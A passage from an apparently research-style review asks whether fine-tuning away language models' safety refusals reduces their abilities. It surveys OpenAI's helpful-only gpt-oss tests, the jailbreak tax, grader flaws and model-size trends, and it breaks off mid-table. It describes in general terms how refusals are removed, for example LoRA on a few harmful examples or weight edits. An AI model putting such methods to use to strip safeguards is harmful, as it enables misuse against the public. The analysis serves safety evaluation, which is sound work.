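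SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests, on which the helpful-only version scored between 42.0% and 48.7%. The summary lists no scores for the original model, so these tests can't show whether removing refusals reduced the model's ability. With browsing and biology training, the score on a test of rare expert knowledge rose from 42.0% to 47.9%, while the score on a virology test fell from 42.2% to 36.4%. The virology test had only 101 questions, so the drop could be due to chance.

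### Cybersecurity scores

Cybersecurity tests should have measured the change in ability more cleanly, because the original gpt-oss never refused any of the tasks, so any difference between it and the helpful-only version would be a difference in ability. But the paper's text gives no numerical score for either version. It reports only that the version with cybersecurity training did slightly better than the original on professional-level puzzles, by less than the margin of error. According to the model card, this version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

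The harder tests required the model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Every model scored 0% without hints, so those runs could not show a loss of ability. OpenAI's model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints, but its paper implies that some did.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early on promising approaches. The model had already been trained extensively in this kind of work, and they were not surprised that more practice on security puzzles hardly helped.

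The paper also refers to tests of both versions on software engineering and AI research tasks. The results would be useful evidence about general ability, but the model card's discussion of these tests does not compare the two versions.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

OpenAI's result fits the findings of *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language models and on models that control robots. When both methods had learned a new task about equally well, reinforcement learning had preserved significantly more of the models' older abilities.

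Their explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers before and after training. Many models can solve the same new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find one whose answers are close to the original model's, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away, depending on who wrote the training answers.

Suppose that a model can respond to a request in three ways. It usually refuses, sometimes complies in its own style, and very rarely complies in the style of some other writer. With p and q again as the probabilities before and after training, the divergence is now

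KL = Σ q log(q / p)

with the new probabilities first, because the earlier order would give infinity once the model never refuses.

| | Original | Closest model that never refuses | Model that imitates the other writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Complies in its own style | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Complies in the other style | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Divergence from the original | – | 2.30 | 4.61 |

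Both trained models always comply, but the imitating one diverges twice as much from the original. In the middle column, each compliant answer has become ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.30, which is the minimum for a model that always complies. If the original complies with probability c, that minimum is −log c, and a model reaches it only by keeping the compliant answers in their original proportions.

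Reinforcement learning gets near this minimum because it trains on the model's own answers. If the reward depends only on compliance, both styles get the same reward, so it doesn't favor replacing one with the other. In practice the model produces its own style nine times as often, so training strengthens that style more. Even a model that always answered in its own style would have a divergence of only 2.41. Supervised fine-tuning on the other writer's answers pushes the model towards them however unlikely they were at first.

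*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same contrast as a difference in where the training samples come from. Supervised fine-tuning averages over a fixed set of answers, and the model is penalized for each one to which it assigns a low probability. Reinforcement learning averages over the model's current answers, so the model is not penalized for missing a good answer that it never gives.

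According to the textbook, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96 across several forms of both methods, accounting for 96% of the variation. They measured the divergence on the new task alone, so in principle one could estimate how much a model had forgotten without testing its old skills. The strong correlation makes the divergence a plausible cause of forgetting, but a third factor could drive both.

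Earlier experiments also provide some support for this. Shi and colleagues' models forgot less after training on answers in their own words, and the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning lost the least in Han and Takahashi's comparison. Neither study compared the two methods on the same task with everything else equal.

It is less clear how well the argument applies to refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues studied models learning new tasks, where the original model often has some chance of producing a good answer. A well-trained chat model may comply with a harmful request only once in a thousand attempts. Then −log c is 6.9, three times its value in the example, and even the method that changes the model least has to change it a lot on those requests. This may do little damage elsewhere if, as Qi, Panda and colleagues found for harmful fine-tuning, most of the change affects the first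 few words of a reply. Nobody has shown that a given divergence on harmful requests reduces general ability as much as the same divergence on a maths task.

The gpt-oss test doesn't show whether reinforcement learning preserves ability better than supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI removed the refusals only by reinforcement learning. The small loss may also have a simpler explanation. Gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, and OpenAI continued with the training system it uses for its reasoning models, so the model could keep its usual format and its habit of reasoning before answering. Training on a dataset of short, direct answers might have damaged both.

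Wallace and colleagues also briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for cybersecurity, training gpt-oss on successful solutions from another OpenAI model. In a second attempt, gpt-oss first reworded the solutions to bring them closer to its own style. Neither attempt improved its scores on security puzzles, and they did not report whether its other abilities declined.

### A developer as the attacker

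OpenAI ran the test with its best reinforcement learning methods and staff who knew how the model had been trained, advantages few outsiders could match. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. The result is therefore a useful estimate of how little of the model's ability a skilled attacker has to sacrifice to remove its refusals.

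The test is much weaker evidence about a typical attacker. The 2023 experiments removed refusals for under $250, mostly by supervised fine-tuning, and an attacker with a similar budget might damage the model more. OpenAI withheld the modified weights and most of the training details to avoid helping attackers. This is sensible, but it prevents others from repeating the training with different settings or running the missing general tests on the same model.

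OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. The results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss, and a weak attempt at making the model dangerous would have made the release look safer. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how dangerous the model could be made, because their training sets were small and their tools simple.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before the release. One reviewer, METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. One of the urgent ones was to report refusal rates before and after the training, and to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded with charts that include the version with only its refusals removed. Readers need that version to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the biology training.

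METR conducted its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the account METR published. METR's recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR objected that OpenAI had not published the scores at which it would class a model as highly dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had set such thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them.

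### Helpful-only versions of other models

OpenAI had already used the same process on other models, including ChatGPT agent, to measure their abilities without interference from refusals. It has since given outside testers such a version. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio received both a launch candidate of that closed model and a "railfree" version with no learned refusals or external filters. Running the same tests on both would give a direct before-and-after comparison on questions the launch candidate did not refuse.

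Testers without a version of the model that doesn't refuse have to correct scores for refusals. In another report, SecureBio compared a pre-release model with Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, which refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. It scored those two models only on the questions they answered. This can overstate a model's ability if the refused questions are harder. For example, a model that answers 40% of a test and gets 70% of those questions right would have a corrected score of 70%. If it would have got only 40% of the refused questions right, its score on the whole test would be 52%.

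A helpful-only model may also have faults that knowledge tests miss. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examined several existing helpful-only models and found that some still refused a portion of the StrongREJECT prompts, expressed regret after harmful answers or agreed with users' delusions. Some also showed emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour well beyond what the training had targeted. Simple training for compliance, with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, often produced many of the same problems.

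Poor steerability was the fault closest to a loss of general ability. The models did not reliably follow standing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. This problem could leave a model's GPQA score unchanged, because GPQA tests scientific knowledge and reasoning.

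## Measuring ability on the questions a model used to refuse

Nearly all the evidence that models keep their ability after safety removal comes from questions they already answered before fine-tuning. The concern is how well they answer the questions they used to refuse, but hardly any fine-tuning experiments have measured how often those answers are correct.

Good scores on ordinary questions are some evidence that a model can also give good answers to questions it used to refuse, because the same knowledge of chemistry can help with both. But the fine-tuning that removes safety training specifically trains the model to answer harmful requests. If the training answers are short or wrong, the model is most likely to copy those faults when a request resembles the training examples, so it could answer harmful requests badly and still do well on exams.

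*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's ability on questions it used to refuse is hard to measure directly. Few people have the expertise to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers also rarely have a version of the model without refusals, so they can't tell how good its answers could have been.

### Making models refuse maths and biology

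Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 GSM8K problems, competition problems from MATH, and 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from WMDP. They measured each model's accuracy, made it refuse the questions, undid the refusals in various ways, and checked the new answers against the solutions.

The researchers produced the refusals in three ways. A standing instruction not to answer maths questions made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the GSM8K problems. Fine-tuning it on 8,790 examples in which the answer was a refusal made it refuse 95.5%. The third method relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safety training. The researchers had GPT-4o reword GSM8K problems to mention weapons, drugs or other alarming subjects while keeping the same numbers and logic, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. Because the rewording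 might have made the problems harder, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if Claude could solve its harmless version.

Training models to refuse questions on one subject did not noticeably damage their other skills. A Llama model trained to refuse maths scored 84.6% on 1,425 MMLU questions from the humanities and social sciences, compared with 83.6% before the training. One trained to refuse biology scored 87.0% on the easiest MATH problems, compared with 88.5% before.

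### Counting only the questions that the model answers

The jailbreak tax is

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy on answered questions) / original accuracy

This is the relative drop, except that the second accuracy leaves out every question the model still refuses. Counting refusals as mistakes would make a model that refuses half the problems and solves all the others look as if it had lost half its ability, even though it has not become worse at maths.

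Before it learned to refuse, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of the GSM8K problems. Suppose that after someone undoes the refusals, it answers 800 of the 1,000 problems and gets 720 right. Its accuracy on the answered problems is 90.0%, and the tax is

(93.9 − 90.0) / 93.9 = 4.2%

With the 200 refusals counted as mistakes, its accuracy would be 72.0% and the apparent loss 23.3%, most of it unwillingness.

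The formula compares accuracy on 800 problems with accuracy on all 1,000, so the tax comes out too low if the model mostly answers the easier ones. For example, if the original model solved 97% of those 800, the real loss is 7.2%. Comparing both versions on the same 800 problems would fix this. The error matters less after fine-tuning that removes nearly all refusals, because few problems are then left out.

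The paper also says that an answer must follow a set format to count as a successful bypass. If the researchers applied this rule strictly, they left answers in the wrong format out of the calculation instead of counting them as mistakes. The tax would then exclude format errors like those LoRA caused in Llama 3.1 in the experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompts

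Fine-tuning was one of the least damaging of the eight methods. Nikolić and colleagues retrained the 8- and 70-billion-weight Llama models on ordinary questions with correct answers and report that this largely preserved accuracy in both subjects. They give the exact losses only in charts.

Some prompt-based methods did far more damage. One that uses another language model to rewrite the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on GSM8K by 91%, so that it solved only about 8.5% of the problems. The highest loss in the paper is 92%. On the reworded problems, Claude lost up to 26% of its accuracy, although some of the methods got it to answer more than 99% of the time. Methods that worked about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so the attack success rate did not predict the quality of the answers. Losses were not consistently larger on harder problems. The method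 that reduced accuracy by 91% on primary-school maths reduced it by somewhat over 80% on the hardest MATH problems.

Many of the wrong answers looked competent. In one example, the model set out a detailed calculation, applied a series of pay rises incorrectly in one step and arrived at 7 instead of 20. A reader who judged the answer by its detail and fluency would have accepted it.

Souly and colleagues had already found a similar effect with 37 prompt-based methods. To separate ability from willingness, they tried the methods on Dolphin, a version of Mixtral that other developers had trained not to refuse, and on GPT-4o with 171 harmless MMLU questions. In both tests, the methods that were best at getting safety-trained models to comply tended to produce the worst answers. These losses arise because the methods change the prompt. A fine-tuned model receives the question unchanged, so prompt-based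 results are a poor guide to how much ability fine-tuning removes. The losses also depend on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller average losses in the strongest newer models.

Fine-tuning removed Dolphin's safety training. Souly and colleagues chose Dolphin because it often gave high-quality answers to forbidden requests. They did not compare it with a version of Mixtral that had never learned to refuse, so its answers may still have been worse than that version's would have been.

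### Whether the fine-tuning result applies to real safety training

The low tax for fine-tuning may come partly from the training data. Nikolić and colleagues retrained the models on correct answers in the same subject as the test, so the models practised the skill that the test measured, which could offset any damage from the training. A stricter baseline would be the original model after training on the same correct answers. People who remove safety training use harmful or identity-shifting examples, which give no practice in maths and may contain careless answers.

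The models had also learned their refusals recently, from fewer than 10,000 examples about a single subject and in most cases in one pass, so the retraining may only have reversed that recent change. Companies teach refusals alongside conversation, reasoning and formatting during post-training, so undoing real safety training could disturb more of the model. But the 2023 experiments removed real refusals with 100 examples or fewer, so removing them does not seem to need more training than Nikolić and colleagues used.

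Claude was the only model they tested that had its developer's own safety training, and they did not fine-tune it. Their result shows that fine-tuning can almost fully restore a skill hidden behind refusals, but not how much ability a model loses when fine-tuning removes its developer's safety training.

### Multiple choice and written answers

Many of the biology questions can also be answered correctly without knowing any biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 79.2%, so if it lost all its biology knowledge but always picked the longest option, its jailbreak tax would be only about 42%. Written maths problems can't be answered this way, which is one reason the tax can reach 90% on them.

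In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) looked for clues of this kind in several tests. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. On HellaSwag it scored 87%, higher than the 83% that Lermen and colleagues reported for their modified Llama 2, which could see the passages.

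Models do not necessarily use these clues when they can see the question. But if they do, part of their score survives even when the knowledge is gone. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B still got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Take again the model whose MMLU-Pro score falls from 0.45 to 0.41, a relative drop of 8.9%. If it could also get 0.23 from the options alone, it has lost

0.04 / (0.45 − 0.23) = 18%

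of the part of its score that depends on understanding the questions.

Writing an answer is also harder than recognising one. When Chandak and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options from GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models they tested. A fine-tuned model can lose the ability to write good answers but still recognise them, as happened in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

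Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model write its answer and a second model compare it with the correct one. On hard MATH problems, this method's agreement with an exact checker was 0.97 or higher, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. For multiple choice, agreement was 0.26.

### Graders that reward confident mistakes

Most harmful requests have no answer key, so researchers have a language model grade the replies. The StrongREJECT grader is instructed to give the higher rating when in doubt, and is not asked to rate whether the content is correct. Souly and colleagues also chose requests that someone with internet access could write a good answer to within an hour. A high score therefore doesn't show that an answer is true or that the model has expert knowledge.

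The grader agreed closely with human raters largely because many of the replies were plainly useless. Its average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.077 over all the replies but 0.196 over those that people had rated above zero. An error that large could easily hide a moderate fall in quality after fine-tuning.

In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested graders on answers that should fail. They collected 154 replies in which models gave deliberately false answers instead of refusing. They also rearranged the steps in 137 harmless how-to guides so that at least one step in each came before something it depended on. Their own grader, SEAV, splits a reply into steps, looks each one up on the web and checks their order.

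| Grader | False answers it passed | Guides it rejected once the steps were out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language-model judge | 57.8% | 71.9% |
| The same judge with web search | 57.1% | 81.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 1.5% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 61.0% |

The last column covers only guides that the grader passed in their original order. The plain judge's figure is less impressive than it looks, because the judge also changed its verdict on 26.6% of guides whose new order still worked.

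StrongREJECT was generally accurate, giving the right verdict on 92.0% of 262 replies with human labels, about the same as SEAV. Its weakness is specific to replies that are detailed, relevant and false. Wu and colleagues did not check that each of the 154 replies was false, so some of the passes may have been correct. But that does not easily explain the gap between 95.5% and 42.2%, since all the graders marked the same replies.

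They then used SEAV to recheck replies that four earlier datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled replies from three of the datasets and none from the fourth. Nobody established which verdicts were right, but the rejections are consistent with Chandak and colleagues' finding that when strong language models graded without an answer key, more than 80% of their errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

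A high StrongREJECT score is evidence that a model whose safety training has been removed writes detailed and plausible answers. The score might not fall even if fine-tuning had made those answers less accurate.

### Averages that hide a lost skill

Suppose a model scores 60% on each of ten tests, and fine-tuning lowers its score on one of them to zero. Its average falls from 60% to 54%, a relative drop of exactly 10%. The model would still be within a 10% utility limit, even though it would be useless to someone who needed only the skill it lost.

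The same thing can happen within a single test, as in the experiment by Cho and colleagues. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) argues that learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another, so it counts answers that change from right to wrong separately from those that change from wrong to right.

Such counts need a correction for luck. If a model guesses at 40% of the questions in a four-option test, both before and after fine-tuning, and the guesses are independent, then

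0.40 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 7.5%

of all its answers change from right to wrong by chance, and just as many change the other way. Without the correction, a model that had forgotten nothing would seem to have forgotten a good deal.

### Long tasks

Most tests require one answer at a time, but a dangerous project could take dozens of steps, and small losses compound over them. If a model completes each step correctly 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 50-step task 61% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 36% of the time. A 1% relative drop in accuracy per step therefore lowers the completion rate by 40%.

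The direct evidence concerns prompt-based methods and is mixed. According to Nikolić and colleagues, models lost little ability on AgentHarm, a 2024 test of harmful tasks that involve using tools, but this result covers only one method of getting past refusals. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on tests that need more reasoning, and an average loss of 40% in a preliminary experiment on a task of this kind. None of the fine-tuning experiments described so far includes published scores on long tasks from before and after safety removal that could show a loss. OpenAI came closest with its simulated network attacks, but every model scored zero without hints.

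### Admitting ignorance

A useful assistant also has to say when it does not know something. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and says it does not know the other 30. If removing its safety training makes it guess at those 30 and it gets 5 right, its wrong answers increase from 20 to 45, but an ordinary benchmark would show an improvement because accuracy rises from 50% to 55%.

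There is some reason to think that removing refusals could also make a model bluff more often, but this is still an open question. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found that refusing for safety and declining for lack of knowledge are distinct inside a model but linked. When they made models less inclined to admit ignorance, the models also answered more harmful requests. But the researchers changed the models' internal states directly instead of fine-tuning them, and they tested how admitting ignorance affects refusal, which is the reverse of the effect in question here.

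Measuring ability on questions a model used to refuse requires both the error rate among the answers it attempts and the share of answerable questions it declines. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test on which Llama 3.1 405B Instruct had the lowest rate of made-up facts among the answers it attempted, but wrongly declined 56.77% of the answerable questions. If fine-tuning made such a model answer everything, its error rate per answer might rise even though it knew as much as before.

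### Refusal scores that change between runs

The jailbreak tax depends on which questions the model answers, and these can change from run to run. Besides repeating the training with different random seeds, Fraser and colleagues gave a single fine-tuned model the same harmful requests five times, with the usual randomness in how it picks words. The results generally varied more than those of the original model. In one case, the same model rebuked the user for a hateful request on one attempt and fulfilled it on another. Accuracy on answered questions can therefore shift between runs just because the model answered a different set.

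Compliance is also a poor measure of how harmful a reply is. Both models in the study complied more often after fine-tuning on Dolly, the ordinary instruction dataset. When the models were asked for hate speech, the average toxicity of Mistral's replies clearly rose, while the Llama model's changed less. One Llama reply that counted as fulfilling a request for insults contained nothing insulting. Fraser and colleagues recommend also rating how harmful each reply is, for instance by checking whether code for a cyberattack is complete and works. They also recommend repeating both the training and the tests, despite the cost.

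### Whether abilities fall together

TamperBench (Hossain et al.) found that fine-tuning that damages a model usually damages many skills at once. A model that has started to repeat itself or ignore instructions, for example, will do badly at almost any task. A few tests should therefore catch most large losses.

Scores on the tests in TamperBench fell together, which is a good reason to use a short list of tests to discard badly damaged models, but a weaker reason to conclude that the rest are undamaged. The tests also consist of ordinary questions, so their agreement can't show how well a model answers the requests it used to refuse.

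### What an adequate test would contain

The most important test questions would be ones that the original model refuses and that have known answers. Rewording maths problems to sound alarming, as Nikolić and colleagues did for Claude, is a practical way to get them, because it works with a model's real safety training and produces no dangerous information. Researchers could take a safety-trained open-weight model, remove its refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, and compare the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the alarming versions with the original model's accuracy on the harmless ones.

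Reworded maths questions do not test dangerous knowledge, though. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training. Researchers could use these versions as the baseline on harmful tasks whose results they can check reliably, such as those in computer security.

Most of the ordinary questions should require written answers, which a second model compares with a correct answer. Such questions can come from existing multiple-choice tests, but Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of theirs because they made sense only with the options. The set also needs instructions whose completion a program can check, tasks with many steps, and questions where the right response is to admit ignorance.

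Each skill needs its own score and enough questions to measure it. Consider an original accuracy of 93.9% and a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' results. With 1,000 problems, the margin of error for a small change is about 1.5 points, or 1.6% of the original accuracy. With 100 problems, it is about 4.7 points, or 5%, which is too wide to tell a negligible loss from a moderate one.

The experiment should also include a second copy of the model, trained with the same settings on harmless answers of similar length and style that leave its refusals in place. Comparing this copy with the original would show how much ability the model loses from fine-tuning itself, and comparing it with the copy that no longer refuses would show how much more the model loses when fine-tuning also removes its refusals. Both comparisons need several training runs, because single runs could differ by chance.

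## Whether larger models lose less

Larger models lose their refusals about as easily as smaller ones when fine-tuned, and they are usually still more capable afterwards. They may also lose a smaller share of their ability, but that depends on the training and the test. Most of the models tested so far have fewer than 15 billion weights, while the most capable open-weight models have hundreds of billions.

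### How easily refusals disappear

The widest comparison comes from Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight chat models from eight series, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, using the same learning rate for every size. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, mostly ordinary book text, of which at most 2% were harmful. They then measured how far each model's StrongREJECT score had risen and fitted the line

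rise in score = a + b × log(number of weights)

where a differs between series and between shares of harmful data, and b is the same for all models. After five passes over the data, b was 0.063, with a standard error of 0.020. With natural logarithms, this means that the score of a model ten times as large rose by about 0.15 more, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

Google's Gemma 2 was the exception. Its larger versions seemed to learn less from the harmful examples than its smallest one, and Bowen and colleagues estimated a 96% probability that this trend is real. The smallest version, with 2 billion weights, was more vulnerable than other models of its size, which may explain the trend without the larger versions being unusually robust. But in the experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the 9-billion-weight version kept most of its refusals under every method except ORPO, which suggests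 that the larger versions have some resistance.

Other tests also found no protection from size. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that LoRA training on only ten harmful examples removed most refusals from Gemma 2 2B, and it reports the same loss of refusals in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Murphy and colleagues add that more recent models appear more vulnerable to fine-tuning than older ones, though the two groups differ in much more than size.

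The trend Bowen and colleagues found does not prove that large models stop refusing more readily. If a small and a large model both stop refusing completely, the large one will usually get a higher StrongREJECT score because its answers are better. They also trained the models to write negatively about a politician, which takes less expertise, and the larger models again learned faster (b was 0.040). So part of the trend probably reflects faster learning. Their main experiments did not measure how much general ability the models kept.

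### Weak answers that look like resistance

TamperBench shows how answer quality can affect a comparison by size. Averaged over the methods meant to do harm, the StrongREJECT score was 0.76 for the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion weights, and 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight one. The two models refused about equally often, 12% of the time for the smaller and 10% for the larger, so the smaller model's lower score may reflect worse answers rather than greater resistance to modification.

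Since a refusal scores zero, dividing each score by the share of requests answered gives the average quality of the answers:

0.6B: 0.76 / 0.88 = 0.86

8B: 0.84 / 0.90 = 0.93

If the small model had answered as well as the large one, its score would have been about 0.88 × 0.93 = 0.82. Roughly three quarters of the gap therefore comes from weaker answers and a quarter from extra refusals. These figures include the 10% utility limit, so the small model's answers were worse mainly because it was less able to begin with.

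TamperBench shows no steady rise in harmfulness with size among models above about a billion weights. With the grader trained to predict StrongREJECT scores, the Qwen3 chat models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights had average harmfulness scores of 0.55, 0.68, 0.62 and 0.69. The Llama 3 chat models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights averaged 0.74, 0.78 and 0.76. The limit also applies to these averages.

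Hossain and colleagues then ran a preliminary test on two larger models. They did 30 runs for each combination of model and method, and used only 64 harmful examples for LoRA.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Llama 3 8B Instruct: 0.83 | Llama 3 70B Instruct: 0.93 |
| LoRA | Qwen3 8B: 0.81 | Qwen3 32B: 0.86 |
| LoRA with added wording | Qwen3 8B: 0.89 | Qwen3 32B: 0.88 |

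The researchers conclude that the larger models are about as easy to modify as the 8-billion-weight ones. The results provide little evidence about lost ability, because the paper gives no MMLU-Pro scores for the larger models and does not state that the utility limit applied to them. If the limit did not apply, the comparison favors the larger models, because letting the search keep badly damaged versions can only raise the maximum it finds or leave it unchanged.

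### From 0.5 to 405 billion weights

The best evidence on how model size affects the loss of ability comes from Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They used LoRA to fine-tune 11 chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on 51 harmful examples. The largest model was Llama 3.1 405B.

They measured three things before and after fine-tuning, and the table shows the scores. The first was the share of 283 questions about biological weapons that the model answered instead of refusing. The second was knowledge, which they tested with WMDP. They took the model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options, so a refusal could not lower the score. The third was the quality of the model's written replies to 100 harmless trivia questions, as rated by Claude 3.5 Haiku.

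| Model | Compliance | WMDP biology | Answer quality | Relative drop in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 0.58 | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.74 | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.70 | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.39 → 0.81 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.96 → 0.85 | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.97 → 0.84 | 13.4% |
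| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.92 | 5.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.69 → 0.55 | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.87 → 0.69 | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.93 → 0.88 | 5.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.89 | 8.2% |

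Knowledge scores hardly changed at any size, except in the smallest Qwen model, but written answers got worse in every model. Earlier experiments showed the same contrast between multiple-choice and written tests. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that larger models lose less quality.

With only 100 questions, many of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. Miller's formula for right-or-wrong answers gives the largest standard error that an average of ratings between 0 and 1 can have, so it can serve as a cautious estimate. It gives a 95% interval for the loss of −0.01 to 0.11 for the 405-billion-weight model and 0.13 to 0.33 for the 8-billion-weight Llama, so the gap between these two losses is probably real. The differences among the three larger Qwen models are well within sampling error, and the 3-billion-weight Llama's smaller loss compared with the 8-billion-weight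 one may also be due to chance.

Training settings could partly explain the Llama trend. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, which roughly indicates how far the weights moved, was at least twice as high for the three smallest Llama models as for the largest. The 405-billion-weight model was also set up differently, with its weights compressed to eight bits and low-rank additions on more of its matrices. For Qwen, however, the product was higher for the three larger models than for the two smaller ones, and the larger models still lost less quality, so gentler training can't fully explain the trend.

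The rating is a narrow measure of ability. The largest original models already scored 0.97, and trivia questions don't require long reasoning. Some of the published training answers are requests for more details rather than complete answers, and a model that copied them would get lower ratings without having lost any knowledge. Large models may simply be better at recognising that a trivia question needs a direct answer.

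Dombrowski and colleagues also removed refusals by editing the weights without training. This made the Llama models more compliant than fine-tuning did, at every size where the researchers could do it, and changed their answer quality by at most 0.02. The small Llama models' losses therefore came from the fine-tuning, not because they stopped refusing. A larger model may lose less from the same fine-tuning, but even a small one can be made to stop refusing with almost no measured loss in answer quality.

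These trends may not apply to the largest recent open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, uses all its weights for every token, while DeepSeek's and Kimi's largest models use only a fraction of theirs, a design called mixture of experts. Gpt-oss-120b has the same design, but OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning and published no comparable test on its smaller version. Refusals and general skills might be spread over the weights differently in mixture-of-experts models, so researchers would need to test several sizes before and after fine-tuning to know whether the trend continues.

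### Does forgetting shrink with size?

Earlier research on ordinary fine-tuning gave conflicting answers. *Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022) found, mostly in experiments on classifying images, that larger pretrained networks forgot less. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that forgetting became worse as language models grew from about 1 billion to 7 billion weights. The paper suggested that the larger models lost more because they had started with higher scores.

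A starting score near chance limits how far a model can fall. If a small model gets 27% on a four-option test, it can lose only 2 points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, whereas a model that starts at 70% can lose 45. Comparing drops in percentage points will make the small model look more stable. Comparing relative drops reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the small model can lose at most 7.4% of its starting score unless it does worse than guessing.

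In more recent experiments, larger models mostly lose less, at least over small ranges of model size. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on the same harmful examples at the same three learning rates. At each rate, the two models ended with similar shares of unsafe answers. The larger model lost a smaller share of its MMLU-Pro score at all but the highest rate. It also lost a smaller share in five of six comparisons on the two maths tests, for which the table gives the relative drops.

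| Learning rate | GSM8K, 3B and 7B | MATH, 3B and 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 7.7% and 2.0% | 1.8% and none |
| Middle | 55.1% and 62.9% | 30.0% and 13.4% |
| Highest | 50.6% and 44.7% | 37.0% and 25.3% |

The advantage was clearest at the lowest rate, where the 7-billion-weight model lost almost nothing. When Cho and colleagues did ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B likewise lost far less than Qwen3-1.7B at the same learning rate. Larger models may be able to learn something new without much damage under a wider range of settings. But in the 2023 results from Yang and colleagues, the 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 lost a larger share of their GSM8K scores than the 7-billion-weight versions, though these differences are within sampling error.

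A second set of runs by Dombrowski and colleagues gives a stronger counter-example. They fine-tuned the same Qwen 2.5 models on 1,000 safe answers to a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. This fine-tuning also removed most refusals from the three larger models, which were all trained with the same learning rate and number of steps.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
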